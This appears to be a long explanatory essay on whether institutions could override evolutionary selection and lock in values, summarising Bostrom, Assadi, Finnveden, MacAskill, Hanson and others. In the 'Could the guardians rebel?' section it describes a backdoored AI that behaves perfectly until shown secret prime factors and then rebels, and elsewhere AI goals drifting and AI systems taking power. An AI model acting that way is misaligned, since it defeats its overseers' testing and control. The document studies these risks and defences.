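Deliberate design might replace competition between wholes. Ofria and the fishers of Alanya both used trial and error to find rules that worked, without waiting for rivals to displace them. But both got quick feedback. Ofria could see replication rates rising, and a fisher knew by morning if someone had taken his fishing spot. A world institution might have to detect changes too gradual for anyone to notice in a lifetime.

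## What would an institution have to do to override selection?

An institution that wanted to protect eudaemonic agents could try to ensure that no maximal replicators ever arose. Or it could accept that some would arise, and try to make replication less profitable for them. Bostrom concludes that prevention can't work alone, and that only a singleton could keep replication unprofitable for long.

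### Stopping replicators from arising

Accidental mutation would be relatively easy to prevent. Bostrom expects advanced agents to check each copy against the original before running it. They could also encrypt the instructions of self-copying machines, so that almost any random change would destroy the machine instead of altering it. Biological parents could scan embryos for unwanted mutations.

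But agents can change without any copying error. Uploads that exchange mental modules might produce combinations with unexpected motives, and a perfectly copied mind can still adopt a new ideology. To prevent such changes, a society might have to forbid enhancement, personal experiments and social reform. Bostrom thinks such a "fossilized" world would be undesirable in itself.

Bostrom suggests a milder safeguard for people who plan to alter their own minds: they could give trusted agents the power to reverse the alteration if their earlier selves would have disapproved of the result. An upload could appoint an unaltered copy of itself. This would help people who want to keep their values, but some people alive today would probably be happy to upload, make many copies of themselves and give up leisure in order to multiply. Preventing new variants achieves little if such people are already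 in the population, and Bostrom sees no way to remove them that is both practical and ethical. He would use prevention only where it takes few resources and the harm is clear, for example in laws against building powerful AI systems hostile to human values.

### Making replication less profitable

Laws are part of the environment that determines fitness, so an institution could change which agents are fittest without changing the agents. It could ban the outsourcing of mental functions, but this would give up all the work that outsourcing does best. Bostrom prefers taxing outsourcing and subsidising eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continues where it brings the greatest returns. The institution would need to restrain only those agents that reduce the total resources available to eudaemonic agents.

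Suppose that replicators' resources grow by 5% a year and eudaemonic agents' by 4%. A 20% levy on the replicators' growth would reduce it to 4% and keep the two groups' shares constant. If both groups start with equal resources and the institution gives the proceeds to the eudaemonic agents, a 10% levy is enough, and both groups' resources grow by 4.5% a year. If a ban instead turned every replicator into a eudaemonic agent, all resources would grow by 4% a year, and after a century the total would be nearly 40% lower than under the 10% levy.

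The market may not need this help. People who love music already pay for it, and governments don't usually tax investment to protect concerts. Bostrom replies that property rights may fail. Powerful replicators could rob eudaemonic agents in a coup, or persuade governments to pass laws that favour replicators. Even if existing property were safe, replicators would take most of the unclaimed resources in space. Eudaemonic agents might also change their values or have descendants who don't share them, which would reduce their numbers unless as many agents moved in the opposite direction.

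Bostrom's remaining reason is that the survival of eudaemonic life is a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Suppose a million people would each pay 50 to guarantee that such life exists in the distant future, and that a fund could guarantee it for 10 each. The fund is worth having. But if one person's 10 raises the chance of success by only one in a million, that contribution is worth 0.00005 to them, so they will spend the money on something else. This problem applies to people who want eudaemonic life to exist no matter who lives it, but someone who wants to enjoy music in the distant future, and expects to be alive then, has a private reason to save.

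### What inspectors would have to find

A levy works only on resources the institution can find. Suppose one millionth of all resources escapes it and therefore grows one percentage point faster than the rest. The hidden resources equal the rest when 10⁻⁶ × e^(0.01 × *t*) = 1, which gives *t* = ln(10⁶) / 0.01, or about 1,400 years. Searching thoroughly enough at the start to cut the hidden share a thousandfold delays this by only about 700 years. The hidden resources catch up after about 2,100 years if a billionth escapes, and after about 2,800 if a trillionth does.

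Inspectors therefore have to keep searching. If they find a fraction *a* of the hidden resources each year and bring them back under the levy, the hidden share falls whenever *a* is greater than 1%. Suppose that a fraction *m* of the taxed resources also goes into hiding each year. As long as the hidden share is small, it settles at about

*m* / (*a* − 0.01).

If evaders gain 1% a year, one millionth of resources goes into hiding each year, and inspectors find 5% of what is hidden each year, the hidden share settles at about one part in 40,000. So detection can be far from perfect, provided that it outpaces the evaders' advantage. If evaders gained 1% a day, inspectors would have to find more than 1% of the hidden resources every day.

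A high average detection rate isn't enough, however, because some evaders will be harder to find than others. If inspectors find 90% of most kinds of hidden resources each year but can't detect one kind, that kind will grow as if there were no inspectors. Selection then favours whatever the inspectors miss, as it did when Ofria's digital organisms evolved to pass his test. Ofria succeeded when he measured replication directly, and tax inspectors might also do better to track which agents are growing than to rely on what agents declare.

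The levy would also need to change over time. If replicators discovered how to grow by 6% a year, the levy would have to rise from 20% to 33%. If an unchangeable constitution fixed it at 20%, the replicators would keep a growth advantage of 0.8 percentage points. But an institution that can easily raise the levy may also be able to abolish it.

### Why restraint in one country might fail

Suppose two countries start with equal resources. One supports eudaemonic life and grows by 4% a year, while the other does not and grows by 5%. After 500 years, the second country has more than 100 times the resources of the first. The first country's levy may work perfectly within its borders, but selection continues between countries. Bostrom expects that the first country would eventually become marginal, disappear or abandon its policy. It might even abandon the policy at once if it foresaw being overtaken.

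Bostrom thinks only a singleton could control evolution, because it would have no rivals to overtake it. He considers whether eudaemonic agents might survive a general war for resources without one. They probably wouldn't all be on the same side. If mind-scanning let agents commit permanently to an alliance, some eudaemonic agents might join the winning side in return for protection, and their allies could never break the deal. But this alliance would in effect be a singleton, and it would have formed through a wasteful and dangerous war.

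The argument assumes that supporting eudaemonic life slows a country's growth and that a richer neighbour can exploit its lead. A country would not fall behind if it reinvested everything and postponed eudaemonic activities such as concerts, as Shulman suggests, and one with a large enough defensive advantage could be safe even if it did.

### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi describes three conditions that could each, in principle, prevent an evolutionary future:

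- A world government bans practices that are competitive but unwanted.
- Separate powers coordinate closely enough to avoid such practices together.
- A strong defensive advantage allows communities to ignore their competitors.

He finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid an evolutionary future if none of these conditions held. But they don't guarantee success. A world government might choose not to restrain competition, and anyone trying to choose the future would also need to know a lot about the long-run effects of their choices.

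Assadi adapts Max Weber's definition of a state to define a world government as one with a monopoly on legitimate force throughout civilisation. Existing global bodies are far from this. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, can withhold help with nuclear power from a country it believes is building weapons, but it can't force the country to stop. A world government might form if national elites gradually handed over more power, or if one country conquered the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and Assadi notes that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15% to something like 95%. Even then, it might not be able to conquer the others if they had nuclear weapons.

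Coordination between separate powers has worked for some problems, including the fishing rota at Alanya and the worldwide limits on CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. Assadi draws on the political scientist James Fearon to explain why even rational parties often fail to reach agreements that would benefit them all.

One obstacle is private information. Suppose two countries dispute resources worth 100, and a war would use up 10 of each country's resources. If they agree that country A has a 60% chance of winning, A expects 50 from a war and B expects 30, so any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both. But suppose A has a secret weapon and knows its chance of winning is really 90%. A now expects 80 from a war, while B still expects 30. These add up to 110, so no division of the 100 satisfies both. A could reveal the weapon, but B might then find a way to counter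 it. Just claiming to have one would prove little, since A would gain from the claim even if it were false.

The other obstacle is commitment. Suppose the two countries agree that A has a 60% chance of winning a war, and they settle peacefully, with A taking 60 and B taking 40. The extra resources then raise A's chance of winning a later war to 80%. B would expect only 10 from that war, so A could demand nearly everything. B would do better to fight now, when it expects 30, than to accept 40 and soon lose most of it.

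Technology might help with both problems. Cryptographic methods might let a country prove that it could retaliate after an attack without revealing where its weapons are. Assadi also discusses a proposal by Jon Hovi and his collaborators that countries signing an environmental treaty should deposit large sums in advance, which they would lose if they broke the treaty. This could work well when the temptation to cheat is small, but it would work less well for a treaty against maximal replication, because a country that expected cheating to win it most of the world would have to deposit nearly everything it owned.

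Rivals might also build "treaty bots" together, robots that automatically enforce an agreement. They would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the design. Assadi cites a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote software for nuclear inspections that looked honest but wasn't. The winning program could make a detector accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling fakes. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid such problems by showing one another their code. Assadi is doubtful, because they may learn very little about what a neural network will do by reading its code.

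He also considers whether prosperity would make agreement easier, since rich people usually care less about each additional dollar and so have less to gain from a risky conflict. But he notes that this depends on human psychology. A maximal replicator with a billion copies might want the next one just as much as the first.

### Is a singleton necessary?

Assadi's list conflicts less than it seems to with Bostrom's claim that only a singleton could override selection. Two of Assadi's three conditions don't require a world government, but Bostrom's broad definition of a singleton doesn't require one either. A singleton could be a shared moral code, a stable alliance of leading powers, or even a world whose advanced cultures had all converged on the same basic values. Assadi also accepts that the line between one state and several is unclear. He isn't sure which the United States was under the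 Articles of Confederation, in effect from 1781 to 1789.

But a treaty can succeed without creating a singleton. The agreement on CFCs has worked without giving anyone supremacy or control over matters such as taxation and territory. If a similar treaty could limit replication, a singleton would be unnecessary.

Limiting replication by treaty would probably be harder than limiting CFCs. A country that secretly kept using CFCs would save some money on refrigerators but gain little power, while one that broke a treaty on replication could grow stronger every year until the other parties could no longer punish it. The others would have to be able to stop it early, and an alliance that could reliably do this to any member would have much of a singleton's power.

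Defensive advantage is a clearer exception to Bostrom's claim, because many independent communities could preserve their ways of life without a common authority. But it protects only what they already hold. If eudaemonic agents have a tenth of all reachable resources when the race to settle space ends, perfect defences let them keep that tenth. A singleton that acted before the race began might have secured most of the rest. So eudaemonic life could survive without a singleton, but there might be much less of it.

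### Limits on copying

Some recent proposals would give institutions part of the control that Bostrom has in mind. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes requiring each copy of an AI agent to be registered when it is created, since agents copy themselves too quickly for anyone to consider each case. Banks, airlines and other companies would refuse to deal with unregistered agents. The person responsible for an agent could be held liable for its unregistered copies, and registered agents might have to report any unregistered ones they met.

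The proposal acknowledges that these rules can't stop people from downloading an open-weight model and copying it onto their own hardware. They only reduce what the copy can obtain from everyone else. But that may be enough to change which agents are fittest. Suppose registered agents grow by 4% a year, while unregistered agents would grow by 5% with normal trade but only 3% without it. Without trade, unregistered agents become a smaller share of the total even if no inspector finds them. The rules lose this effect once there are enough unregistered agents to trade with one another and do without the registered economy.

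The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a temporary limit on AI development. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the project's researchers don't think people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down. The two governments would let factories sell advanced chips only to licensed customers, and inspectors would look for the chips already in use. According to the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A*, the AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of those chips.

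In the levy example, that would be a very large leak. If the other 1.5% of computing power grew one percentage point a year faster than the rest, it would catch up in about 420 years. To catch up in ten years, it would have to grow about 42 percentage points a year faster. So a search that is good enough for a ten-year delay could be much too weak for a permanent limit on replication. Even during the delay, a secret project might do serious harm without catching up.

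### Dividing space in advance

Enforcement is harder in space because news of a violation could take millions of years to reach anyone able to respond. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) therefore proposes that each probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent AI to enforce a few universal rules. This "nightwatchman" would stay more powerful than anyone else in the colony and would prevent colonists from seizing others' property, creating astronomical amounts of suffering or endangering the rest of the universe. It would also stop any probe that didn't carry a copy of the nightwatchman or that broke rules against wasteful racing. Colonists could otherwise govern themselves.

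Bostrom made a similar suggestion in 2004, but relied on the colonists' own motives. A singleton would send only colonists with a fundamental desire to obey its basic laws, including a law that their descendants must share this desire. As technology improved, they would check their descendants more and more carefully, so that the probability of defection approached zero.

That probability would also have to fall fast enough. Suppose 1 in 100 lineages defects in the first generation, 1 in 101 of those remaining in the second, 1 in 102 in the third, and so on. The risk approaches zero, but after 10,000 generations only about 1% of the lineages are still loyal. If the risk instead starts at 1% and halves every generation, about 98% remain loyal however long the process continues.

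Forethought wants the nightwatchmen to be almost perfectly reliable, because one rogue star system might be able to trigger vacuum decay and destroy everyone. It notes a trade-off between using one design and many. For example, if each design has an independent 1% chance of a fatal flaw, and all the nightwatchmen share one design, there is a 1% chance that they are all flawed. With ten designs, it is extremely unlikely that all of them are flawed, but there is almost a 10% chance that at least one is. Using many designs is therefore safer if failures stay local, but riskier if a single failure can destroy everything.

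Forethought accepts that choosing the rules would be a form of lock-in and that the surveillance might have to cover every large industrial site. It suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once the expansion of the universe had put galaxies out of one another's reach. Forethought would probably oppose the idea if nobody could guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow set of rules.

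Another approach is to settle who owns what before anyone leaves. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* points out that seriously delaying risky activities in space may take more international agreement than is feasible. It describes deciding early how to allocate property and resolve disputes as especially promising. If everyone respected the allocation, arriving first would no longer win extra territory, so there would be much less reason to burn resources for speed.

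*Carving up the future* cites as a precedent the treaty that Spain and Portugal negotiated within 15 months of Columbus's return in 1493. It divided the Americas between them, although they had no maps of the new lands. The treaty shows that rivals can quickly divide territory they know very little about. It is less encouraging about enforcement and fairness, because England and France, which were not parties to it, later founded colonies on the Spanish side of the line, and nobody consulted the people who already lived there.

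There are similar doubts about dividing galaxies. *On owning galaxies* says that expecting today's property rights to survive superintelligence, so that people could exchange company shares for galaxies, is a failure of imagination. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that permanent rights to space in the AI Futures Project's scenario reflect how wealthy people were before advanced AI. Even the poorest would be rich by present standards, but they would remain an underclass forever. Such an allocation could remove the reason to race but give most people a reason to want it overturned.

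### The dangers of central control

A singleton strong enough to restrain replicators could also oppress everyone else. Bostrom ends his 2004 paper by warning that creating one might reduce some risks while increasing the risk of permanent global oppression. Today, a badly run country may lose people to its neighbours, learn from them, fall behind them or, in extreme cases, be invaded by them. A world under one authority would have none of these safeguards.

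Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might maintain a variety of societies. Less successful societies could then learn from more successful ones. But if the successful societies could also take over the rest, selection between them would begin again. The singleton would therefore have to let ideas spread between societies while limiting how far each society could expand.

Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that a global totalitarian government might be especially stable because it could stagnate without falling behind anyone. Caplan adds that "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than one that forbids only the changes that threaten the regime. An institution set up to stop dangerous replicators would face the same temptation, because banning all new kinds of mind is easier than working out which ones are dangerous.

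In *Will World Government Rot?*, Hanson worries about a slower form of failure, in which global governance gradually decays. Old software becomes harder to change as its parts grow more dependent on one another, and legal systems seem to have the same problem. Older companies tend to grow more slowly, and empires eventually fall. But the biosphere and industries with many competing firms seem to keep renewing themselves. Hanson asks whether global governance would decay or renew itself, and whether keeping it simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay. He is arguing by analogy and doesn't claim to know why some systems rot and others don't.

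Replicators could also capture the institution instead of evading it. In the levy example, the tax takes 1% of their resources each year, so they could spend almost that much on lobbying and still gain if they got it abolished. The people who benefit from the tax would have the same free-rider problem as the contributors to Bostrom's fund. A singleton would also have no external threats, and Hanson says that people in large political systems become freer to compete for special privileges as such threats weaken.

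A competent government might be worse than a decaying one. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson considers a world run by futarchy, his proposal that people vote on goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. He expects this to be much more effective than present forms of government. If its goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might suppress every rival while the population shrank comfortably towards extinction, and its control over selection would prevent anyone from correcting the mistake.

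Some of these dangers depend on how the institution comes about. *How to make the future better* warns that even a democratic country might become autocratic if it dominated the world after AI had made human labour economically and militarily unnecessary. It suggests developing advanced AI through a multilateral project to reduce this risk. Assadi thinks multilateral coordination may be a more promising goal than world government. He adds that if competition does shape history more than deliberate choice, we should doubt that we can stop it by choosing well.

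Carlsmith compares restraining competitors to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children because of a prophecy that one would overthrow him. He still thinks the best futures probably require substantial limits on competition, at least to restrain locusts. Banning only locusts would leave far more freedom than banning every agent that replicates quickly. But a locust and a patient art lover could behave identically during a race for resources, so enforcing the narrower ban might require inspecting what agents want.

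## Could values be held fixed for millions of years, and what would selection do to them?

A levy on replicators works only as long as someone wants to collect it. If a government collects it for 10,000 years and then loses interest, selection resumes. An institution would have to keep its aims fixed for far longer than any institution has so far to override selection permanently. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that technology could make this possible.

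### The claim and its limits

Finnveden and colleagues consider five views of the long-term future. The first four are that humanity will almost certainly die out within a million years, that Darwinian pressure will drive intelligent life towards maximal reproductive fitness, that moral reflection will lead everyone to the same higher goal, and that the future will stay unpredictable for ever. They defend the fifth, that a civilisation could become stable in many different forms and that early events could determine which.

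They assume that people have developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It needn't be cleverer than us. They then make three claims:

1. People could store detailed specifications of values far into the future without losing any information.
2. With enough investment, people could build AI-run institutions that would competently pursue those values until something outside stopped them.
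3. If most of the world's economic and military powers set up such an institution and let it defend itself, it could last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

Finnveden and colleagues argue that such an institution is feasible, not that anyone will build one. Perhaps hardly anyone would want one they couldn't later change, or perhaps most people would end up with similar values after enough thought. They also don't claim stability requires enormous effort, since values might stabilise by default once technology stopped changing and powerful people stopped dying.

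Under the 2023 definition, a feature of the future becomes locked in at a given time if a very well-informed observer would have been quite uncertain about it before then and much less uncertain afterwards. Extinction counts, as does the departure of many independent groups into space if it makes global coordination permanently impossible. According to *What is lock in*, Riedel had earlier defined lock-in as a singleton with stable values. The 2023 definition doesn't require a singleton, so competition could also lock in values.

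### Storing values

A text preserves only a small part of what its writers thought. For example, we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about moral problems that new technology has created. A stored mind could answer such questions. It might be an emulation of one of the institution's founders, or an AI that had discussed thousands of difficult cases with the founders.

Digital storage also makes errors, but computers can find and repair them. Suppose that three computers store the same bit, and each has a one in a million chance of corrupting it before the next check. The majority is wrong only if at least two are wrong, which has a probability of about 3 in a trillion. With five computers, the probability is about 1 in 10¹⁷. Other error-correcting codes achieve similar reliability with less extra storage. Computers can protect a long calculation in the same way, by repeating each step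 on different hardware and passing on the most common result.

This doesn't help if a meteorite hits the building, so an institution would also keep copies in many places. Suppose it has ten copies, each with an independent 1% chance of being lost in any period, and it replaces lost copies from the survivors at the end of each period. The probability of losing all ten in the same period is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. Over a billion periods, the probability of this happening at least once is about 10⁻¹¹.

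Now suppose some shared cause, such as a flaw in software that all ten sites use, has a one in a million chance of destroying every copy in each period. Over a billion periods we should expect about a thousand such events, so the institution is almost certain to fail. Adding an eleventh copy with the same flaw would not help. To have a 99% chance of surviving a billion periods, the institution would have to reduce the probability of a shared failure to about 10⁻¹¹ per period.

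Whether values could stay fixed for millions of years therefore depends much more on the risk of something making every copy fail at once than on how reliable each copy is. The cause could be physical, but it could also be a persuasive argument or a clever attack.

### Keeping the institution loyal

An institution needs staff who will act on the stored values. Human staff also want other things, such as status and survival, and must eventually hand over to successors. Finnveden and colleagues propose using AI systems for every task the institution's survival depends on. These systems could make mistakes but must never deliberately work against the institution.

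Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that AI systems will pursue the aims they are given. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant institution would have an easier problem than today's developers, because it could ban competing systems, accept slow and expensive methods of checking its own, and manage without AI more capable than a human. They suspect this version of the problem is solvable with enough time and effort. But if powerful AI is widely deployed before the problem is solved, they expect rule by AI systems with other aims rather than a return to ordinary human politics.

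Even a loyal AI system's goals might change as it learns. Humans seem to store values as a mixture of habits, intuitions and ways of thinking, and if AI systems do the same, new experience could alter their goals. An error-correcting code wouldn't detect this change, because the computer would have processed the experience correctly.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards. The institution could frequently reset its workers to a thoroughly tested state. Workers that needed long experience could have supervisors with less exposure to whatever might change them. For important decisions, the institution could start fresh copies of the original mind, explain the situation to each in a different way, and let them discuss it. If nine judges each had an independent 10% chance of a wrong answer, a majority would be wrong about once in 1,100 cases.

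Using these methods on conscious systems would raise serious ethical problems, just as constantly resetting people would. The paper discusses them partly because an unscrupulous government might use them anyway.

### Surviving disasters and rivals

Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a permanent collapse. If that risk stayed constant, a civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. For a 99% chance, the risk would have to be about 100 times lower.

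There is fairly good reason to expect that a civilisation of machines could survive natural disasters. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight and kills plants, but machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy. Biological diseases wouldn't affect them either. They would have to leave Earth eventually, since most life here will probably die out in one to two billion years as the Sun changes. That allows plenty of time to settle a few nearby star systems.

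Finnveden and colleagues assume that the institution begins with uncontested military and economic dominance over any human opponents. It would then have to stop anyone from building comparable forces, acquiring weapons that could destroy the world, or escaping into space to found a rival. In the extreme case, it could assign one loyal AI to watch each person. At the 2022 computing prices they give, this would cost around $88,000 per person a year, so they rely on computing becoming much cheaper and the world much richer. They also think that much less surveillance might be enough.

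They regard the arguments about storage and defence as solid, and the argument about loyalty as less certain. They are especially confident about millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could survive that long without further progress. For a trillion years, they think success is more likely than not if we ignore aliens. They give such stability at least a 20% probability of being feasible.

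### Can the interpretation stay fixed?

Preserving a rule doesn't settle how to apply it to new cases. Suppose a charter guarantees one vote to every person, and a program then makes a million copies of itself. If each copy counts as a person, the program's owner may control enough votes to win the next election. If the copies count as one person, a million minds with different experiences may have to share a vote. Either reading could seem faithful to the founders, and the choice would greatly affect how much agents gain by replicating.

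The institution could start up copies of the founders and ask them. But these founders would first need to learn what programs are, how the copies live and why anyone disagrees. If their answer depended on the order in which they heard the arguments, it wouldn't be clear which answer expressed the original values. A majority vote can remove random differences between the founders, but not a change that affects most of them in the same way. If an argument would persuade 90% of them to abandon the charter, asking more founders only makes that result more certain.

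Finnveden and colleagues reply that a sufficiently cautious institution could avoid the argument. It could choose an acceptable but inferior policy, build weak AI systems to recognise dangerous ideas, and stop its other systems from encountering them. At the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

This makes the claim more plausible but narrower. If everyone who thinks carefully enough ends up with similar values, only institutions that refuse to think carefully can preserve a wide variety of other values. Finnveden and colleagues accept this. An institution that wanted to keep improving its understanding of ethics could fix its method of reflection and leave the conclusions open, but then nobody could predict which values it would end up with.

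Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, doubts that immortality would stabilise values much. Firms, clubs and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change. People change their minds within a lifetime. Software doesn't age, but its owners keep altering it.

The examples refute the claim that immortality alone is enough. An analysis by Sandberg, which Finnveden and colleagues cite, supports this point. It suggests that without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power for only four more years. The examples are weaker evidence against the claim that resetting and testing could preserve values. A company can't restore its founder from a backup whenever its managers disagree about its purpose. If it could, the founder's wishes would probably last longer, though an old backup might give poor advice about an unfamiliar market.

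### Could the guardians rebel?

Many regimes have fallen because soldiers or officials turned against them. Replacing these people with loyal AI would remove that danger, but replacing them with copies of the ruler might not. In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded himself and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. MacAskill thinks such a regime could last indefinitely without outside interference. However, Finnveden and colleagues point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of Stalin who agreed completely about communism could still disagree about which of them should be in charge.

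An AI could be designed to lack personal ambition, but its makers would have to verify this. Finnveden and colleagues describe one way in which testing might fail. Multiplying two huge prime numbers is easy, but working out which primes produced a given result can be practically impossible. A system could therefore behave perfectly until it saw the factors of a particular number, and then rebel. Testers who didn't know the factors could never trigger the rebellion, but anyone who had chosen the primes could do so at will. As solutions, Finnveden and colleagues propose supervising systems closely whenever they receive an unprecedented input, and examining their internal workings directly.

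Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty about less intrusive forms of control is cybersecurity. A single hack might cause much more damage in a centralised world than in a divided one. Such a hack would be a shared cause of failure, as in the earlier example, and the institution's uniformity would make it worse. Using several different designs would reduce the danger but also introduce differences for selection to act on.

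Formation Research, a group concerned with lock-in risks, accepts that digital error correction could make a regime extremely stable. It therefore proposes ways to weaken that correction, such as adding random noise to the controlling AI, restarting it regularly, or designing it to wear out. It admits that noise would usually make the system worse at everything, including useful tasks.

Restarting seems especially unreliable as a remedy, since the institution in *AGI and Lock-in* restarts its systems to preserve their values. If a restart restores the original dictator, it undoes any moral progress the dictator has made. It helps only if other people can use the interruption to take control, or if they choose what the system restores. Formation Research notes that its proposals apply to roughly human-level systems and that some would fail against a superintelligence.

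### What if something unforeseen happens?

New technology has changed values in the past. Farming, for instance, brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy. Finnveden and colleagues think that an institution with a large enough lead could survive such changes, because a new invention would be unlikely to let a powerless faction overtake everyone else.

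That is plausible for inventions that make their owners somewhat richer. It is less reassuring for an invention that lets a small group destroy the world, so the institution may have to control research. Halting technology would avoid dangerous inventions, but it would also prevent the institution from developing defences against dangers it hadn't yet discovered. This might be worthwhile for a few thousand years, but over billions of years the institution would need enough technology to leave Earth.

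A list of known dangers can't show that the total risk is below some tiny number. If the known dangers have a combined probability of 10⁻¹² per period, but there is a 1% chance that we have missed one with a probability of 10⁻⁶ per period, the chance of failure over a billion periods is about 1%. Long-term stability can still be plausible, but we should be no more confident in it than we are that the list is complete, however good the calculations about storage are.

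### Hanson and Karnofsky on competition

As an example of lock-in, Holden Karnofsky's 2021 essay *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* describes a community of digital people whose ruler controls the software of their virtual world. The ruler could program this world to return to an earlier state whenever a different party or religion became dominant. Someone outside could still destroy or hack the computer running this world, but it might be light-years from anyone who wanted to.

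Hanson objected that competition between societies would keep the world changing. In his reply, *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Karnofsky accepts that this would be harder to remove than other sources of change. Technology could greatly reduce ageing, generational turnover and natural disasters, while governments that controlled everything at home could still attack one another. He gives three reasons why this competition might nevertheless end:

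- The first society to develop advanced AI might quickly gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead and consolidate power.
- The major powers might divide the galaxy between them and commit themselves not to invade one another.
- Settlements in space might be much easier to defend than to attack.

Each is possible, but none follows from the ability to preserve values digitally. The dispute is therefore largely about whether someone will become secure enough to use that ability. Hanson doubts that one AI project would suddenly pull so far ahead. He adds that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would face alien competitors in roughly a billion years. This is a good objection to lock-in that lasts for ever, but it still allows lock-in that lasts hundreds of millions of years.

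Karnofsky also points out that continued competition needn't make the future unpredictable. Hanson himself expects it to produce a world of beings who work nearly all the time. If so, the details might keep changing while the values that matter most became stable. Karnofsky contrasts this with a future of "true dynamism", in which important events remain unpredictable, and suggests that people might have to protect such dynamism deliberately.

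### MacAskill on small beginnings

MacAskill argues that some effects of what we do now could be avoidable and extremely persistent, and could predictably change how good we should expect the future to be. He calls this *persistent path-dependence*. He is replying to people who think that, apart from extinction, the effects of anything we do now will eventually fade. Society need not stay the same for effects to persist. For example, a world under American leadership after the development of advanced AI might change repeatedly, yet still end up with different values from a world that began under Chinese leadership.

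Rulers might also be able to choose the preferences of new AI systems, and perhaps of children. They could then create a population that sincerely supported them, and might not need surveillance to enforce loyalty. A community of ordinary citizens might, with good intentions, encourage its members to make themselves permanently incapable of accepting views it considered abhorrent. This could prevent later generations from discovering that the community had been wrong.

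MacAskill suggests that temporary power could become permanent. A government that is secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the next forty. He calls this *lock-in escape velocity*. If each term is twice as long as the last and the government has a 10% chance of losing power in each, it has a 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%, chance of surviving 17 terms, which add up to about 1.3 million years. If every term lasted ten years instead, its chance of governing that long would be practically zero. The argument depends on the government being able to keep lengthening its terms. No past government has been able to do this, but MacAskill thinks advanced AI could make it possible.

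MacAskill estimates that, overall, the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread. If there were only two outcomes and they were equally likely, a reduction of a third would correspond to becoming about 79% confident of one of them. He thinks most of the reduction will come from things other than human extinction or an AI takeover. The estimate is a judgement and isn't derived from a model. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* finds his arguments "surprisingly robust" but expects many attempts to improve the future to have little or no effect. It also makes their average benefit conditional on significant path-dependence arising this century.

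We can't tell from any of this whether the values that persist will be ones people chose or ones competition produced. Selection and lock-in can interact in four ways.

### Selection can erode the values

An institution may try to fix its values and fail because fitter values spread. For this to happen, different values must arise within the institution or enter from outside, keep their differences as they spread, and spread faster than the institution can suppress them.

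Japan almost completely suppressed guns during a long period of isolation. After an American fleet arrived in 1853, the government rearmed its forces with guns, presumably because it feared well-armed foreigners. As with farming, selection acted on a practice rather than on people. Finnveden and colleagues take this case from Jared Diamond and use it to show how outside pressure can end a stable policy.

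A tiny advantage is enough if it lasts, as with resources hidden from a levy. If a variant starts with a trillionth of all resources and its annual growth rate is 0.003 percentage points higher than everything else's, it will hold half of all resources after about 920,000 years unless somebody suppresses it. A charter that seemed perfectly stable for the first half million years might therefore already be failing.

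### Lock-in can end selection

If the institution works, it stops selection on the values it protects. To work, it must have no serious rivals, either because it is a singleton or because outsiders can't take what it holds. Its guardians must not vary in ways that affect which of them gain influence, and it must prevent replication from changing the values of the population it governs.

In Karnofsky's example of a resetting world, if one religion has larger families and becomes dominant, the world returns to its state before that happened. The believers may have been fitter, but their advantage no longer accumulates. Finnveden and colleagues also expect accurate copying to prevent anything like a virus from evolving by accident. Systems with different experiences would still differ slightly, but the institution could remove many of these differences by resetting the systems.

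Selection could still act on traits that the rules ignore. Suppose the virtual world resets when its ruling party changes, but not when its people become more obedient. Employers could keep copying the most obedient workers until everyone was obedient, without triggering a reset, because the same party would still be in power. To protect eudaemonic agents, the rules would have to cover whatever makes their lives worth living, and the founders would have to know what that was.

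Ending selection might also remove the process that created some of our values. In his keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop in December 2025, Beren Millidge argued that human values evolved through Malthusian competition and tend to drift without it. A locked-in institution would try to stop that drift directly. If it failed, there would be no competition to correct the result, though people might not like the correction.

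### Selection can settle into a lasting equilibrium

Competition, the first of two mechanisms that Assadi describes, may lock values in without any institution trying to. This requires that technology and other conditions stop changing which types are fit, that selection has enough time to act, and that the resulting mixture of types resists newcomers.

Assadi's example is a civilisation spreading through space whose inhabitants gradually adapt to settling it as efficiently as possible. Goals that don't help with this might disappear, much as whales lost their feet.

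At present, technology may change too quickly for this. Assadi mentions the saying that generals always fight the last war, which assumes that the next war will be different. In the earlier example, one type started at 1% and grew 0.1 percentage points a year faster than the rest. If a new technology removed that advantage after 50 years, the type would have reached only about 1.05%. Assadi therefore thinks that the prominence of choice and imitation in modern history is weak evidence that selection won't matter later.

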